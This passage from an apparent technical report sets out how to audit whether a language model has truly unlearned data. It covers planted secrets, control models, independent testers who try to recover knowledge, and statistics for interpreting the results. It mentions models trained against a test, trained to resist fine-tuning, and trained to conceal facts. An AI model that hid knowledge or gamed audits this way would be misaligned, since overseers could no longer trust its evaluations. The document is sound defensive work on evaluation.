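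Before training begins, the developer creates test secrets, such as invented people with random birth years. Half go into the training text and later into the forget set, while the other half stay out of both as controls. Because the years are random, nobody can work them out from general knowledge, and the auditor knows exactly how much information each one contains. If testers guess the birth years of the people in the training text more accurately than those of the controls, the difference must come from the model.

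The model has to learn the planted secrets in much the same way as the real ones, because unlearning can look more effective on facts learned through fine-tuning, as it did with the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study. A developer should therefore scatter the planted secrets through the pretraining text and repeat them about as often as the real material. Even then, testing with planted secrets cannot measure what a user could infer about a real procedure from related knowledge, because the developer chose secrets that are impossible to infer.

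A reference model shows how well a model without the material does on the same tests. It should go through the same recovery attempts as the treated model, with the same data and effort. Several reference models are better than one because they show how much results vary by chance. Developers who cannot afford even one at full size could train smaller models with and without the material to learn how the tests behave, though the results may not carry over to a large model.

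Several testers should then try to recover the secrets without sharing methods. One might use only questions, another probes and a third retraining. The developer should not know all the tests in advance, given what happened when Song and colleagues trained models against a test. Testers who retrain the model should try a wide range of training settings, as Deeb and Roger did with a model built to resist fine-tuning.

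If the developer used a known mapping, such as a shift of the activations, the testers should undo it before they start, since an attacker who learns the mapping will do the same. They should also compare the treated model with the original. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes making that comparison a regular part of auditing, so that people who ask for their data to be deleted can get evidence that it was. The paper suggests measuring how clearly the differences between the two models separate the forget set from the retain set.

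A clear separation on that measure also lets an attacker identify which texts the developer wanted to remove. The paper proposes strengthening the signal inside the model, where an auditor can read it, and hiding it in the model's outputs. This could work for a model that users reach only through a company's interface. But anyone can inspect the inside of a downloadable model, so strengthening the signal there would create a leak that the unlearning method had not.

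The developer should repeat the audit whenever testers get better tools or a more capable model becomes available that could infer more from the same traces, and should keep the planted secrets and reference models to do so. Once users have downloaded a model, a later audit can only show the developer how serious the problem is.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose the original model answers 80 percent of a set of four-option questions correctly, and the treated model answers 70 percent after the recovery test. The raw ratio that Deeb and Roger use is 70/80, or 88 percent. Guessing inflates this figure, and a model that had recovered nothing would still get 25/80, or 31 percent. Subtracting the guesses gives the share of the knowledge that came back:

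(70 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 82 percent.

The right figure to subtract is the score of a model without the knowledge, which may be higher than 25 percent. The table uses 31 percent, from Deeb and Roger's control test, and 46 percent, the score from always choosing the longest answer on WMDP's biology questions.

| Score of a model without the knowledge | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Not subtracted (raw ratio) | 88% |
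| 25%, random guessing | 82% |
| 31%, a control model after the same retraining | 80% |
| 46%, always choosing the longest answer | 71% |

With planted secrets, the auditor can also convert accuracy into bits. If each secret is one of four equally likely values and testers get a share p of them right, their answers carry on average at least

2 − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂ 3 bits per secret,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is a form of Fano's inequality, which links the error rate of a guess to the information behind it. An accuracy of 25 percent gives 0 bits, 70 percent gives about 0.64 and 80 percent about 0.96. Unlike a ratio of scores, this connects directly to the definition of removal, under which the figure would have to be zero for every possible tester.

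Small tests add uncertainty. Deeb and Roger used 157 questions in each test and averaged two runs. At that size, a measured accuracy of 70 percent could reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 65 to 75 percent. The chance-corrected share could then be anywhere from 73 to 91 percent, before allowing for error in the original model's score.

A lucky score can also look like a leak. A model that guesses on 157 four-option questions has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least 49 (31 percent) right. Testers usually try many training settings and report the best result, which makes such a score more likely. Trying many settings is a fair way to imitate an attacker, as long as the control model gets the same number of attempts.

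### When nobody recovers anything

Suppose testers make 500 independent attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of 500 failures would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006.

If about 500 attempts in a row fail, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.6 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

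Even if every attempt in an audit fails, the true success rate may be high enough for an attacker to exploit. If the rate were 0.5 percent, testers who made 500 independent attempts would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing them all fail. An attacker who made 1,000 such attempts would have a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

The attempts must also be independent. If the testers used 50 basic approaches and made ten small variations on each, the ten variations on an approach might all succeed or fail together. The test then contains only 50 independent attempts, and the limit rises to about 6 percent. In either case the limit applies only to these testers and their methods. Someone with a different method could have a success rate of 100 percent.

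### Why a leak counts for more than a clean result

If a tester recovers a secret that they could not have guessed and that was not in their own materials, it must have come from the model. One such recovery is enough, even if every other tester fails. This is easiest to establish with planted secrets that have many possible values. Recovering a random eight-digit number is practically conclusive, because a guess would be right only once in 100 million tries. A correct answer to a four-option question proves little, since a guess has a one in four chance of being right.

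When an attempt to recover information fails, the information may be gone or the tester may have missed it. A failure is more reassuring if the test usually finds information that is there. Auditors can estimate how often it does by running the test on models they know are hiding something, as Deeb and Roger did with a model they had trained to conceal some people's birthdays.

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the knowledge is still there or gone, and the test finds hidden knowledge 80 percent of the time. After a clean result, the probability that the knowledge is still there is

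(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17 percent.

Two more clean results from equally good and independent tests would bring the probability of hidden knowledge below 1 percent. If all three tests miss the same kinds of hidden knowledge, the probability stays close to 17 percent. The 80 percent detection rate is an estimate from models in which the auditors chose where to hide the knowledge, and a real unlearning method may hide it in a way they didn't think to try.
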